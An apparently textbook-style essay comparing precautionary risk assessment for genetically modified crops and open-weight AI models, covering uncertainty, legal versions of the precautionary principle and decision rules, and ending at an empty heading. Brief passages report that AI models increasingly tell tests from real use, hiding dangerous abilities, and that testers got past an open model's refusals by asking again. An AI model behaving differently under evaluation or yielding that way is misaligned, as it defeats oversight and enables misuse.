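# Precautionary risk assessment under scientific uncertainty: genetically modified crops and open AI models

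## Risk, uncertainty and ignorance in decisions about new technology

Precautionary risk assessment is the set of methods and rules that regulators use when they must decide about a technology before scientists can say how much harm it will do. A regulator can allow the product, restrict it, forbid it or wait for more studies. Waiting is also a decision, since it delays any benefits of a product awaiting approval and prolongs any harm from one already on sale. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "evidence dilemma", in which a government that acts early may entrench measures that do not work, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

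Supporters of the precautionary principle argue that a lack of scientific certainty alone does not justify leaving a serious threat unaddressed. Supporters of an evidence-based approach want governments to base restrictions on demonstrated or well-supported harm and to judge those restrictions by their measured effects. The two sides have argued over genetically modified crops for about thirty years, and a similar argument has now begun over powerful AI models that anyone can download.

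### The two cases

A genetically modified (GM) crop is one whose genetic material has been altered by laboratory techniques that the relevant law defines. Most GM crops grown since the mid-1990s are insect-resistant, herbicide-tolerant or both. Insect-resistant plants use a gene from the soil bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* (Bt) to make a protein that kills certain insect larvae when they feed on the plant. Herbicide-tolerant plants survive a weedkiller such as glyphosate, so a farmer can spray the whole field and kill only the weeds. Unlike a new pesticide or plastic, GM crops reproduce. Pollen can carry the added gene into a neighbour's field or, where the crop has wild relatives nearby, into wild plants. Seed falls from lorries, and seed left in the soil comes up among the next crop. Farmers also save and trade seed. How much this matters depends on the plant and the place. Soybeans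 mostly pollinate themselves, while oilseed rape crosses with wild turnip, a common weed in Europe.

An AI model's weights are the numbers, fixed during training, that turn an input into an output. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private and offers access only through its own service, while the developer of an open-weight model lets anyone download, run and modify them. Most open-weight models are not fully open source, because the developer withholds the training data and code. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Bengio and colleagues, but copying one costs almost nothing. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) that after publishing the weights, a developer can no longer watch for misuse, ban a user, repair a safeguard in every copy or withdraw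 the model. Safeguards trained into the weights are often weak. When AISI tested DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, on hacking tasks, the testers got past its occasional refusals by asking again a few times.

Openness also brings benefits that a closed service cannot easily match. A hospital can run the model on its own machines, so patient data never leave the building, and no supplier can change or discontinue the version it relies on. Researchers who study what happens inside a model need the weights. Small teams can adapt a model to a minority language that a large company would neglect. An open model can also be far cheaper. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI put the cost at $12.50 a task for the closed Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for V4-Pro. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, add that open weights let outsiders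 check a developer's claims and spread power over AI beyond a few companies and countries. Some of these contributors have an interest in the matter because they work for Z.AI, which publishes models itself. Most of their list, however, agrees with the two government-backed bodies.

### The four steps of risk assessment

The conventional method of risk assessment predates both genetically modified crops and open AI models. In 1983 the US National Research Council, part of the National Academies, divided risk assessment into four steps, which the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) still follows. The steps are easiest to understand using a chemical as the example, because the method was designed for chemicals.

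1. **Hazard identification.** Assessors ask whether the substance can cause a particular harm, such as cancer, at all.
2. **Dose-response assessment.** They work out how the likelihood and severity of the harm change with the amount.
3. **Exposure assessment.** They measure or estimate how much of the substance reaches people, how often and for how long.
4. **Risk characterisation.** They put the three together into a judgement of the risk, and state the assumptions behind it.

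Risk depends on exposure as well as hazard, so a deadly poison in a sealed drum is a large hazard but a small risk as long as the drum stays intact.

EPA's *Conducting a Human Health Risk Assessment* sets out the arithmetic for the second step. Suppose the highest dose at which rats in an experiment show no harm is 5 milligrams per kilogram of body weight per day. Assessors generally divide by 10 because people may be more sensitive than rats, and by 10 again because some people are more sensitive than others. The result, 0.05 milligrams per kilogram, is a daily dose that a person can probably take for a lifetime without appreciable risk. If every dose in the experiment did some harm, assessors start from the lowest one and generally divide by another 10.

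That procedure assumes a threshold below which a dose has no effect. For carcinogens whose mechanism it does not understand, EPA typically assumes no threshold. It draws a straight line from the bottom of the observed data down to zero and estimates the risk by multiplying the exposure by the line's slope. The same small dose can therefore be judged safe under one procedure and be assigned a small cancer risk under the other, and experiments at high doses may not settle which is right. D. Warner North, writing in the National Research Council's *Issues in Risk Assessment* (1993), says that assessors have to fill such gaps by choosing among scientifically plausible options. The factors of ten are one such choice, and because they are cautious, conventional risk assessment already includes some precaution.

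The gaps are wider at every step for a living plant or a downloadable model. Hazard identification fails when nobody thinks to look for the harm, or when the test misses it. Bengio and colleagues report that AI models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so a dangerous ability can go undetected before release. Dose-response assessment fails when there is no meaningful dose. An experimenter can double the amount of a chemical in a rat's feed, but nobody has a curve that relates a model's test scores to the number of attacks that will follow its release.

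Genetically modified crops and open AI models perhaps differ most from chemicals in how their exposure can be assessed. For a chemical, assessors can combine a measured concentration with the time people spend in contact with it, and EPA has them consider both the average person and someone near the 90th percentile of exposure. Seed can reproduce and model weights can be copied, so the amount first released is a poor guide to the amount eventually in use. The developer of an open-weight model often cannot measure exposure after release either, because, as Tse and colleagues note, it can no longer see who is running the model or trace a particular misuse to its source.

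All of these gaps carry over into risk characterisation, where reporting a single figure can hide them. EPA tells its assessors to state their major assumptions and to separate scientific conclusions from policy judgements. The 1983 report said that the next stage, choosing a regulatory response, "necessarily requires the use of value judgments" about acceptable risk and reasonable cost.

### Risk, uncertainty, ambiguity and ignorance

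Most of this vocabulary comes from a distinction the economist Frank Knight drew in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921). In a situation of *risk*, people know how outcomes are distributed across a group of similar cases, either by calculation, as with dice, or from past statistics, as with fire insurance. In a situation of *uncertainty*, they do not know the distribution, usually because the situation is too unlike any other to be grouped with similar cases. The first approval of a new kind of crop and the first open release of a model with some new ability are both situations of uncertainty.

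Stirling (2016), in *Precaution in the Governance of Technology*, extends the distinction into a matrix of four states of knowledge, based on how well people can characterise the possible outcomes and how well they can characterise the probabilities.

| State | Outcomes | Probabilities | GM crop example | Open-weight AI example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | Known | Known | Cross-pollination between maize fields a set distance apart, which field trials have measured | Errors per thousand pages when a clinic transcribes notes of a kind it has already checked |
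| Uncertainty | Known | Not known | Insects evolving resistance to the Bt protein, which biologists foresaw but could not date | A novice using a downloaded model to help make a biological weapon |
| Ambiguity | Disputed | Possibly well known | A trace of GM pollen in an organic field, which matters a great deal to the grower and very little to a toxicologist | AI ability spreading to more countries, which some people count as a benefit and others as a security threat |
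| Ignorance | Some not thought of | Not known | An effect on soil life through a mechanism that nobody has described | An unforeseen ability that a model gains from a technique invented after its release |

Ambiguity differs from the others because more data will not necessarily reduce it. A grower and a toxicologist may agree on how much pollen crossed the fence and still disagree about whether it did any harm. Stirling infers from rational choice theory that a society with divergent values cannot have a single "sound scientific" answer to a regulatory question. That seems right as a limit on what scientists can settle, but governments can still act, since legislatures regularly settle conflicts of value by voting.

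The clear cases of ignorance are in the past, because a present-day example can only suggest where a surprise might come from. Stirling names the thinning of the ozone layer, hormone-disrupting chemicals and bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE, or mad cow disease). In his account, the mechanisms and outcomes in these cases were themselves unexpected, so assessors lacked what they needed even to set up a probability calculation. He also warns against using the matrix to sort technologies into categories, because its four states usually occur together in one decision.

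Some philosophers doubt that the distinction between risk and uncertainty matters in practice. According to the *Introduction to the Special Issue on Climate Ethics*, Dominic Roser argues that policymakers almost always have some probability estimate and should use the best one available, even if it is poor. Knight himself partly shared this doubt. He thought that a person facing a single decision turns an opinion into something like "a successes in b trials" and treats it like any other probability. However, *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis*, a background document to the European Food Safety Authority's rules, acknowledges that assessors sometimes cannot make any quantitative judgement of a source of uncertainty, most often when the problem is new or complex.

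Suppose that releasing a product gains 10 units of value if it turns out harmless and loses 100 if it turns out harmful, while a ban yields 0. Release then has a positive expected value only if the chance of harm is below one in eleven, or about 9%, because at that point ten chances of gaining 10 offset one chance of losing 100. One expert puts the chance at 2% and another at 20%, and neither can show the other to be wrong. Their average is 11%, which favours a ban. If the regulator trusts the first expert twice as much as the second, the weighted average is 8%, which favours release. Roser is right that the regulator has numbers, but the decision depends on how much to trust each expert, and a regulator who published only "8%" would conceal that.

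People often disagree about which state of knowledge they are in. Drew Kershen and Henry Miller argued in 2015 that genetic engineering is a refinement of older plant breeding and poses no unique risks. They relied on a 1989 National Research Council report, which found molecular methods more precise and their results easier to predict. Millstone, Stirling and Glover replied in *Regulating Genetic Engineering* (2015) that talk of "risk" presumes somebody can confidently assign probabilities to every problem and benefit, and that only tests of particular products can establish whether they are safe. The two claims are less opposed than they sound, because a method can be more predictable than its predecessor and still produce an individual plant that needs testing.

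### False positives and false negatives

A regulator can err by restricting something harmless (a *false positive*) or by allowing something harmful (a *false negative*). With a fixed amount of evidence, making one error less likely usually makes the other more likely, because the evidence is noisy and the regulator has to set a threshold for restriction.

In a hypothetical trial, harmless products score 0 on average and harmful ones score 2, and the scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A regulator that restricts everything above 1.64 will wrongly restrict 5% of harmless products and let through 36% of harmful ones. If it lowers the threshold to 1, both error rates become 16%. If it raises the threshold to 2.33, it restricts only 1% of harmless products but lets through 63% of harmful ones. Better evidence can reduce both errors at once. With four times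 as much data, the standard deviation halves, and a threshold midway between the two averages gives error rates of about 2% each. But collecting that much data takes money and usually time, which again raises the problem of delay.

BSE is a standard example of an expensive false negative. For a decade after scientists identified the disease in 1986, the British government maintained that it was in effect equivalent to scrapie, a sheep disease widely assumed to be harmless to humans. By then the problem was more uncertainty than ignorance, since officials could name human infection as a possibility. BSE did infect humans, and 177 people in Britain had died by June 2014. Millstone and colleagues put the cost of eradicating it in time at about £20 million and the eventual cost to the government at more than £20 billion. On those figures, eradication was worth paying for if the chance of disaster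 was above roughly one in a thousand, even before counting the deaths. The researchers add that if eradication had succeeded, no evidence would have shown that the money was well spent.

This makes it hard to judge precaution by its results, but the difficulty applies to both kinds of error. If a regulator forbids a harmless crop, nobody observes the harvests it would have produced. BSE was also chosen as an example in hindsight. To know whether spending £20 million on every comparable scare would have been sensible, we would also have to count the scares that came to nothing, which Millstone and colleagues do not attempt.

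Developers of closed AI models have sometimes avoided a straight choice between the two errors. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies could not rule out, from their tests, that new models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The companies released the models with additional safeguards. A developer that publishes weights has less room for this compromise, because users can remove many of the safeguards.

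## What the precautionary principle requires

Supporters of the precautionary principle disagree about what, if anything, a government must do about a serious but unproven threat. The official texts also differ on this point, so officials can invoke the principle either to ask for another study or to impose a ban.

### From German law to international law

The term "precautionary principle" translates the German *Vorsorgeprinzip*, which means something like "foresight principle". West German lawmakers wrote it into air and water law in the 1970s. O'Riordan and Cameron (1994), in *Interpreting the Precautionary Principle*, describe the German idea as much broader than its translation. It included preventing risks and also justified state planning of the economy and technology, partly so that nature would have room to absorb human mistakes. They list six ideas that people had attached to precaution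 by the early 1980s. One is that whoever proposes a change bears the burden of proof, and another is that those who did the most ecological damage in the past should be more cautious. They add that by no means all six had formal approval in international law.

The first international version, in the UN General Assembly's World Charter for Nature (1982), was one of the strictest. It declared that where the possible adverse effects of an activity are not fully understood, "the activities should not proceed". Five years later, after German proposals, the countries around the North Sea accepted a milder version, agreeing that they might have to control discharges of the most dangerous substances before "absolutely clear scientific evidence" showed a causal link to damage. In 1992 governments put the principle into the Rio Declaration at a UN summit on environment and development. The Maastricht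 Treaty of the same year made it a basis of European environmental policy without defining it.

### Four texts compared

The Swedish philosopher Per Sandin found in 1999 that most versions of the principle share four parts. *Five charges against the precautionary principle* (Sandin, Peterson and colleagues, 2002) arranges them as a conditional: if there is a threat, and the threat is uncertain, then some kind of action is mandatory. To make a version usable, its supporters have to specify which hazards count, how much evidence is enough, what kind of measure to take, and whether officials must take it or are only permitted to.

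The table applies this grid to Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration and three later texts. Around 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists wrote the *Wingspread Statement on the Precautionary Principle* in 1998, at a conference convened by the Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN), an American advocacy group. The Cartagena Protocol is a treaty on moving living GM organisms, such as seed, between countries. Governments adopted it in January 2000, a few days before the European Commission, the EU's executive, published its guidance, *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000).

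| Text | Threat | Uncertainty | Action | Command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rio Declaration, Principle 15 | Serious or irreversible damage to the environment | Lack of full scientific certainty | Cost-effective measures to prevent the damage | Governments may not use uncertainty as a reason for postponing action |
| Wingspread statement | Any harm to human health or the environment | Some causes and effects not fully established | "Precautionary measures", with no further detail | Somebody should take the measures, and the activity's proponent bears the burden of proof |
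| Cartagena Protocol, Article 10.6 | Adverse effects of a living GM organism on biodiversity in the importing country, with human health also taken into account | Too little knowledge of how large the effects could be | A decision about the import that avoids or reduces the effects | Uncertainty does not prevent the importing country from deciding |
| Commission's Communication | Dangerous effects on the environment or on human, animal or plant health, beyond what the EU has chosen to accept | A scientific evaluation that cannot determine the risk with enough certainty | Anything from a research programme to a ban | Officials must respond, but may decide to do nothing |

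Only the Rio text sets a high threshold for the threat. Minor, reversible harm does not trigger Principle 15, whereas any harm triggers the principle under the Wingspread wording. The Commission instead compares the possible effects with the level of protection the EU has chosen. It calls the choice of an acceptable level "an eminently political responsibility", so the same laboratory finding could trigger the principle in one country and not in another. In *Precaution and the Precautionary Principle*, Purnhagen and Wesseler (2025) criticize the EU courts' definition for omitting irreversibility, which they consider central to the economic case for delay.

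The texts agree more closely on uncertainty than their critics sometimes suggest. Sandin and colleagues found no authoritative version of the principle that demands action without particular evidence of a possible hazard. The Commission wants regulators to attempt all four steps of a conventional risk assessment before they decide, and to consider minority opinions held by credible scientists. But none of the four texts sets a minimum standard of evidence. The Wingspread phrase "not fully established scientifically" applies equally to a well-supported suspicion and a very weak one.

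Versions of the principle differ most in what they command. Sandin and colleagues call the Rio text "argumentative" because it restricts the reasons a government may give for not acting, but does not require it to act. Under the Rio text, a minister may refuse a measure because it costs too much, but not because the harm is unproven. They class the Wingspread statement as "prescriptive" because it calls for measures. Many writers label the two versions "weak" and "strong", but Sandin and colleagues dislike those labels because the difference is one of kind, not degree.

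They also consider argumentative versions rather trivial, because hardly anyone would defend the inference from "nobody has proved it harmful" to "we can ignore it". That may be true of philosophers, but less so of regulators. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* cites the link between asbestos and lung disease as a case where officials disregarded possible harm for lack of scientific proof, often until it was too late to prevent severe damage. A rule against this inference is therefore useful if people with power keep making it.

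### Three readings of the principle

People who cite these texts usually have one of three rules in mind.

- **No excuse:** uncertainty is not a valid reason for doing nothing.
- **Justification:** an uncertain threat can be reason enough to act.
- **Ban until safe:** nobody may go ahead until somebody has shown that the activity is safe.

The Rio Declaration supports only the no-excuse reading. The Cartagena Protocol has similar negative wording, but in practice it supports the justification reading, because it confirms that a country may refuse or restrict an import on incomplete evidence. This matters to importing countries because trade law generally requires scientific grounds for such restrictions.

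European law also first used the principle to justify protective measures. In 1998 the European Court of Justice upheld a ban on exports of British beef that the Commission had imposed because of BSE. The judges held that the EU's institutions "may take protective measures" without waiting until the reality and seriousness of a risk become fully apparent. The EU's food law also uses the word "may". By 2018, in a case about pesticides, the EU's General Court described the principle as requiring authorities to take appropriate measures against specific potential risks. European authorities have a separate legal duty to protect health and the environment, and once they can no longer cite uncertainty as a defence for inaction, that duty can oblige them to take measures they were previously only allowed to take.

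The clearest support for banning an activity until it is shown to be safe is in the World Charter for Nature, a non-binding resolution. The Wingspread statement comes close. It puts the burden of proof on the proponent, which suggests that the activity should stop if the proponent cannot meet it. But the statement does not say so, and a precautionary measure can also be a warning label. The Commission accepts a ban until safety is shown for certain classes of product. Under European law, companies need approval before they can sell medicines, pesticides, food additives or GM crops. The Commission describes such schemes as treating a product as dangerous until the company does the scientific work to show otherwise, but it refuses to make this a general rule.

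None of these texts was written with AI in mind. Three cover only the environment and health. The Wingspread Statement calls for a precautionary approach to "all human endeavors", but it has no legal force. Anyone who applies the principle to open-weight models is therefore borrowing its reasoning rather than invoking existing law.

### "Approach" and "principle"

The English text of Principle 15 refers to a precautionary "approach", and some governments have insisted on that word. The United States has opposed "principle" in international negotiations because a legal principle can be a source of law, which a court may use to uphold or strike down a decision. Others consider a "principle" stricter than an "approach". In fisheries, where scientists are nearly always uncertain about the stocks, some lawyers feared that a "principle" would stop all fishing, and proposed an "approach" as a more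 flexible alternative that takes account of costs and local capabilities.

The texts show no consistent difference in strictness between "principle" and "approach". Sandin and colleagues point out that the Swedish version of the Rio Declaration uses the Swedish word for "principle". The Commission quotes Principle 15 as a statement of the precautionary principle and doesn't distinguish between the terms. The American concern about courts is better founded, because European judges do treat the principle as law. Purnhagen and Wesseler use "approach" for the economic reasoning about when it is worth waiting for more information, and "principle" for the legal rule built on that reasoning.

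### The Commission's conditions

The Commission published its Communication partly to stop governments from using precaution to disguise protectionism. Once officials decide to act, the Commission expects their measure to meet six conditions.

- **Proportionality.** The measure should fit the chosen level of protection and should not aim at zero risk. Officials should consider milder options than a ban, such as reducing exposure or setting a provisional limit, although in some cases a ban is the only possible response.
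- **Non-discrimination.** Officials should treat comparable situations alike and different situations differently, unless they have objective grounds for doing otherwise. A product's country of origin is not such a ground, and nor is the way it was made, if officials use either one arbitrarily.
- **Consistency.** The measure should be similar in scope and nature to those already in force in equivalent areas where the scientific data are complete.
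- **Examination of benefits and costs.** Officials should compare action with inaction, in both the short and the long term. The comparison includes an economic analysis where one is feasible, but also whether the public will accept each option, and health takes precedence over economic considerations.
- **Review.** The measure stays in place while the science is incomplete and the risk still seems too high. Officials should re-examine it as new findings arrive.
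- **Responsibility for evidence.** Officials can make someone responsible for producing the missing evidence. That may be the producer or importer, but they should decide this case by case.

These conditions do not allow a ban based on fear alone, but they constrain a determined government less than they seem to. A measure must be proportionate to the level of protection the government chooses, so a very cautious government can justify a very strict measure. Non-discrimination depends on which cases count as comparable. Purnhagen and Wesseler note that the EU does not require GM authorisation for plants that breeders produce by using radiation or chemicals to cause random mutations. People disagree about whether the difference in method is an objective ground for treating these plants differently.

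The review condition is probably the weakest. The Commission ties review to scientific progress rather than a date, which makes sense if research continues. But a ban can remove both the opportunity to collect field data and the company's reason to pay for it. The evidence may then stay incomplete for years, which keeps the ban in place.

### What the principle is not

Precaution differs from *prevention*, which deals with harms that people already understand. The Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *The Precautionary Principle* (1999) describes the prevention principle as a requirement to prevent pollution instead of correcting it afterwards. A rule that keeps a known toxic weedkiller out of streams is prevention. Under Sandin's (2004) more exact definition, people take a precaution against a bad outcome if they intend to prevent it, do not believe it is very probable, and have good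 reasons to think both that it might happen and that their action would help. The same measure can therefore change category as knowledge improves. Removing asbestos from a building is prevention today, but it would have been a precaution early in the twentieth century. Purnhagen and Wesseler argue that interpreters of EU law often fail to distinguish clearly between the two.

*Safety factors* are a form of caution inside the risk assessment, which comes before the decision. Assessors apply these factors of ten to animal data and need a measured dose to start from. The Commission reserves the precautionary principle for the people who then make the decision, particularly where the data are too poor for such extrapolation. Some scholars disagree and want precaution to shape the assessment as well, for instance by changing which harms assessors look for.

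*Prudent avoidance* is a more modest policy, best known from the debate about electromagnetic fields around power lines. Its supporters recommend reducing exposure where this is cheap and easy, for example by routing a new line away from a school, even though the evidence of harm is weak. It does not support expensive measures, which the precautionary principle can support if the possible harm is bad enough.

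Critics of precaution responded with the *innovation principle*. According to the OECD's *The PP and innovation*, the European Risk Forum, an industry-backed think tank, proposed it in a 2013 letter to the presidents of the EU institutions. The forum asked officials to assess and address the effect on innovation whenever they consider a policy or regulatory decision. The idea now appears in many policy documents, but unlike the precautionary principle it has no legal basis. It also differs in that it adds an item to the assessment without guiding decisions when the evidence is poor. The Commission's fourth condition already covers lost benefits, so the two principles can coexist in theory. The disagreement is about how much weight those benefits should get, and the OECD notes that calls to "balance" the two principles leave open what to balance and how.

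### One bad laboratory result

Suppose a company wants to sell a GM maize that makes a new insecticidal protein. In one laboratory experiment, 15 of 50 lacewing larvae that ate the protein died, compared with 5 of 50 that did not. Chance alone would produce a gap that large only two or three times in a hundred. Lacewings help farmers by eating crop pests. The regulator has evidence of a hazard but no estimate of exposure, because nobody has grown the maize outdoors and nobody knows how much of the protein a lacewing would swallow in a field.

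On the no-excuse reading, the regulator cannot dismiss the experiment because it proves nothing about fields. The regulator can still make almost any decision, including approval. It could reasonably conclude that losing some lacewings in maize fields is neither serious nor irreversible, in which case Principle 15 does not apply. It could also find that every available safeguard costs more than it is worth.

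Under the justification reading, the regulator may act on this one result, and the Commission's conditions limit how. A permanent ban looks disproportionate when a field trial on a few isolated hectares could supply the missing exposure data. To be consistent, the regulator would also check how much harm it tolerates from insecticide sprays, which may kill more lacewings than the maize would. The company could pay for the trial, and the regulator would review its decision when the results came in. This seems the most sensible way to handle the case, but it follows mostly from the conditions, since the justification reading alone would also have allowed a ban.

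If regulators apply a ban until safe literally, it forbids the field trial that could show the maize to be safe, because the trial is itself a release into the environment. The Commission avoids this by allowing exceptional use "for test purposes". With that exception, a regulator who favours a ban until safe and one who favours justification might both permit a trial and no sales in the first year.

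The two readings differ when the trial is inconclusive. Suppose it finds 5% fewer lacewings in the GM plots, with a margin of error of 15 percentage points. The company has not shown that the maize is safe, so it still cannot sell any under a ban until safe. Under the justification reading, the regulator may extend the restriction or decide that the remaining doubt is small enough to accept. Field results are often inconclusive, so this difference could decide many cases.

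Now suppose the product is an open-weight model. In one laboratory study, novices who used it completed more steps of a dangerous biological procedure than novices who had only a search engine, but nobody knows whether that advantage would carry over to a real attack. The no-excuse reading again rules out one argument and leaves the decision open. The justification reading offers fewer intermediate options than it did for the maize, because weights that anyone can copy can't be confined the way a field trial can be confined to a few isolated hectares. The developer could first offer the model through a closed service, or to vetted researchers, and study how people use it. But a closed service has monitoring and safeguards that downloaded weights lack, so a reassuring result there would be only partial evidence that open release is safe. To get complete evidence about open use, a regulator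 would have to allow the release.

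## Whether the principle is coherent

Some critics argue that any version of the precautionary principle precise enough to settle a case either contradicts itself or conflicts with ordinary standards of rational choice. This objection is more basic than the complaint that the principle is too strict. It mostly doesn't apply to the no-excuse reading, because that reading settles so little. The dispute is about precaution as a *decision rule*, one that picks one option from a list.

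### One choice under three rules

In the earlier example, two experts disagreed about the chance that an imaginary product would be harmful, and a weighted average of their estimates came to 8%. The table shows the regulator's choice. All the figures are invented.

| | Product is harmless (92%) | Product is harmful (8%) |
|---|---|---|
| Release | +10 | −100 |
| Ban | 0 | 0 |

Under *expected value*, the regulator multiplies each outcome's value by its probability and adds the results. Release comes to 0.92 × 10 − 0.08 × 100 = 1.2 and a ban comes to 0, so the regulator narrowly favours release.

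Under *maximin*, the regulator picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Release could end at −100 and a ban cannot end below 0, so the regulator bans the product.

Under *minimax regret*, the regulator picks the option with the smallest maximum regret. Regret is how much worse an option turns out than the best alternative would have been. Releasing a harmful product has a regret of 100 and banning a harmless one has a regret of 10, so the regulator again chooses the ban.

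Neither maximin nor minimax regret uses the 8%, so both would lead to a ban even if the chance of harm were one in a billion. The two rules can give different results when the possible loss is small. If a harmful product caused a loss of only 5, maximin would still lead to a ban, but minimax regret would lead to release, because the regret from missing a gain of 10 would be larger than the regret from losing 5. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Anthony Chisholm and Harry Clarke prefer minimax regret as a version of precaution because it gives some weight to lost benefits.

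Sven Ove Hansson prefers maximin to minimax regret, and illustrates the difference with a dying lake. Adding iron acetate might save the lake, might be unnecessary because the lake will recover anyway, or might fail. Hansson values the lake's death at −12 and the chemical's effect on animals that drink the water at −5. The worst case is −17 with the chemical and −12 without it, so maximin favours leaving the lake alone. The maximum regret is 5 with the chemical and 7 without it, when the chemical would have saved the lake, so minimax regret favours adding it. Hansson considers leaving the lake alone the precautionary choice because it avoids the worst case, though somebody who cares mainly about the lake could reasonably disagree.

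### When maximin is reasonable

Maximin is a poor rule for general use. Suppose one option yields either 7 or 6 and another yields either 15 or 5. Maximin requires choosing the first option even if the second is 99% certain to yield 15. In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner therefore proposed a "core" precautionary principle, which uses maximin only in cases that meet four conditions. He based them on the work of the political philosopher John Rawls, and the Encyclopedia summarises them roughly as follows.

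1. Nobody can know the probabilities, or the estimates are extremely insecure.
2. The decision-makers care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
4. The threats are realistic.

The threat in the release table is realistic, since 8% is not a remote chance. If 8% of a long series of similar products had proved harmful, the estimate would be reliable and the regulator would have no reason to use maximin. But this 8% depends on how far the regulator trusts each expert, so it may be fair to call it "extremely insecure".

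The table cannot show whether the regulator cares about the possible gain. An extra 10 may matter little if it means slightly cheaper animal feed, and a great deal if it means a treatment for a disease. A loss of 100 is also not unacceptable just because it is ten times the gain. Anyone who puts +10 and −100 on the same scale accepts that enough chances of the gain can make up for the loss. Jonathan Aldred interprets Gardiner's principle as applying where no potential gain could outweigh the bad outcome, and in such a case the regulator should not have used a single scale. The table as it stands therefore does not meet Gardiner's conditions, and his principle gives the regulator no reason to override the expected value of 1.2.

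A GM ornamental grass might come closer to meeting the conditions if it had a realistic but unquantifiable chance of overrunning a wetland and people considered that loss unacceptable, because few of them would mind going without the grass. An open-weight model that hospitals want to use would probably not meet them, even if nobody could estimate the chance of serious misuse, because its users care a lot about the gain.

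Greg Bognar argues that maximin is redundant even where Gardiner's conditions hold. A regulator with no probabilities could treat all outcomes as equally likely and then maximise expected value. With equal chances, release scores −45 in the release table, so this method also favours a ban. However, the answer depends on how the regulator divides up the outcomes. If the regulator lists ten harmless outcomes and one harmful one, all equally likely, release scores 0, and with an eleventh harmless outcome the method would favour release. Maximin avoids this problem, because splitting an outcome into several does not change the worst case.

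### Possible catastrophes on both sides

Gardiner's requirement that threats be realistic matters because of an objection by Neil Manson, summarised in Turner and Hartzell's *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* (2004). Manson considers a version of the precautionary principle he calls the "catastrophe principle", under which the mere possibility that an activity will cause a catastrophe is enough to require a remedy. But the remedy might also cause a catastrophe, so the principle rules it out on the same grounds as the activity.

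The objection resembles a reply to Pascal's wager. Pascal argued that the possibility of eternal punishment is reason enough to believe in God. Critics reply that there might equally be a God who punishes people for believing out of self-interest.

This is hard to see in the release table because a ban scores 0 in both columns. Suppose someone adds a third column for a new crop disease that only this product resists, with a loss of 150 under a ban and none under release. The ban now has the worst outcome, so maximin favours release. The decision has been reversed without any evidence of such a disease, and someone else could reverse it again by imagining a loss of 200 under release.

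Most defenders of precaution reply that a bare possibility isn't enough. The philosopher Jeroen Hopster writes that all scholars of the principle seem to agree that a threat must be realistic. David Resnik suggests judging a threat's plausibility by criteria such as coherence, explanatory power and precedent. A threat can be plausible by these criteria even if nobody can estimate its probability.

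Turner and Hartzell object to this reply that the more evidence a regulator demands before calling something a threat, the less the principle applies to the uncertain cases it was meant for. They call this the threshold problem. The problem is real, but a regulator can require more than a conceivable harm without requiring an established one, by asking for a known route to harm. Pollen from GM oilseed rape, for example, has a known route into wild turnip.

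Requiring a realistic threat does not always settle which choice is the precautionary one, though. Releasing an open-weight model could plausibly enable a biological attack, but withholding the weights might slow researchers' response to a natural epidemic. The regulator then has to compare two realistic dangers.

### The risks of regulation

In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), the American law professor Cass Sunstein argues that a strong version of the principle gives no guidance because it forbids every option. This version requires governments to regulate every possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. A risk needs only minimal scientific plausibility to count, and Sunstein argues that every option, including doing nothing, carries a risk of this kind.

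Sunstein supports the claim about options with two arguments. The first is that regulation can take away benefits. Slow approval protects patients from badly tested drugs but also keeps useful drugs from them, and a ban on GM food would stop "golden rice", which contains a precursor of vitamin A, from helping people in poor countries. The second is that regulation can create substitute risks. A country that bans nuclear power may burn more coal, and strict limits on arsenic may make local water systems so expensive that people dig private wells with even more arsenic in them. Sunstein claims only that the strong principle counts against both allowing and restricting GM food, not that the food's benefits outweigh its risks.

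He attributes the principle's popularity to human psychology. People dislike losses more than they like equal gains, so they pay little attention to benefits they never receive. They also tend to believe that nature is benign and to worry more about unfamiliar risks than familiar ones. They therefore notice the danger on only one side, which makes the principle seem to give an answer.

Drawing on the economist Alan Randall, the Encyclopedia calls Sunstein's target a straw man. It points out that most versions of the principle apply only to severe harms, and that the dangers of regulating and of not regulating are usually unequal. The first point holds for the Rio Declaration but not for the Wingspread statement, which any harm can trigger. To support the second, the Encyclopedia relies on historical cases in which governments ignored early warnings. These cases have the same weakness as the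 BSE example because they were chosen in hindsight.

Sunstein accepts weaker versions of the principle and would match the response to the strength of the evidence. Weak evidence might justify more research, stronger evidence might justify telling the public, and still stronger evidence might justify controls. The two sides are therefore closer in practice than his title suggests.

The philosopher Daniel Steel tries to construct a coherent version of the principle by interpreting proportionality as two requirements. *Consistency* means that the version of the principle that recommends a precaution must not also recommend against it. *Efficiency* means choosing the least costly precaution that passes this test. The regulator first chooses a safety target and counts any failure to meet it as harm, then uses the lowest standard of evidence at which the principle gives consistent advice.

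Suppose, for example, that a regulator assessing golden rice aims to avoid serious harm to children's health. If any conceivable harm counts, the principle forbids both growing the rice, which might have some unspecified toxic effect, and banning it, which might leave children deficient in vitamin A. The regulator might then decide to count only harms with a documented mechanism. Vitamin A deficiency would count and the unspecified toxic effect would not, so the principle would rule out only the ban. If a feeding study later found a toxic effect, both harms would count, and the regulator might look for a remedy that avoids both, such as vitamin supplements or fortified flour. If each of these met the target, efficiency would favour the cheaper one.

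Steel's requirements are a good answer to the charge that precaution must forbid everything. However, they let the regulator choose the safety target. The efficiency requirement also compares the costs of precautions with each other rather than with the harm they prevent, so a consistent version of the principle could still be far too expensive.

### Peterson's impossibility theorem

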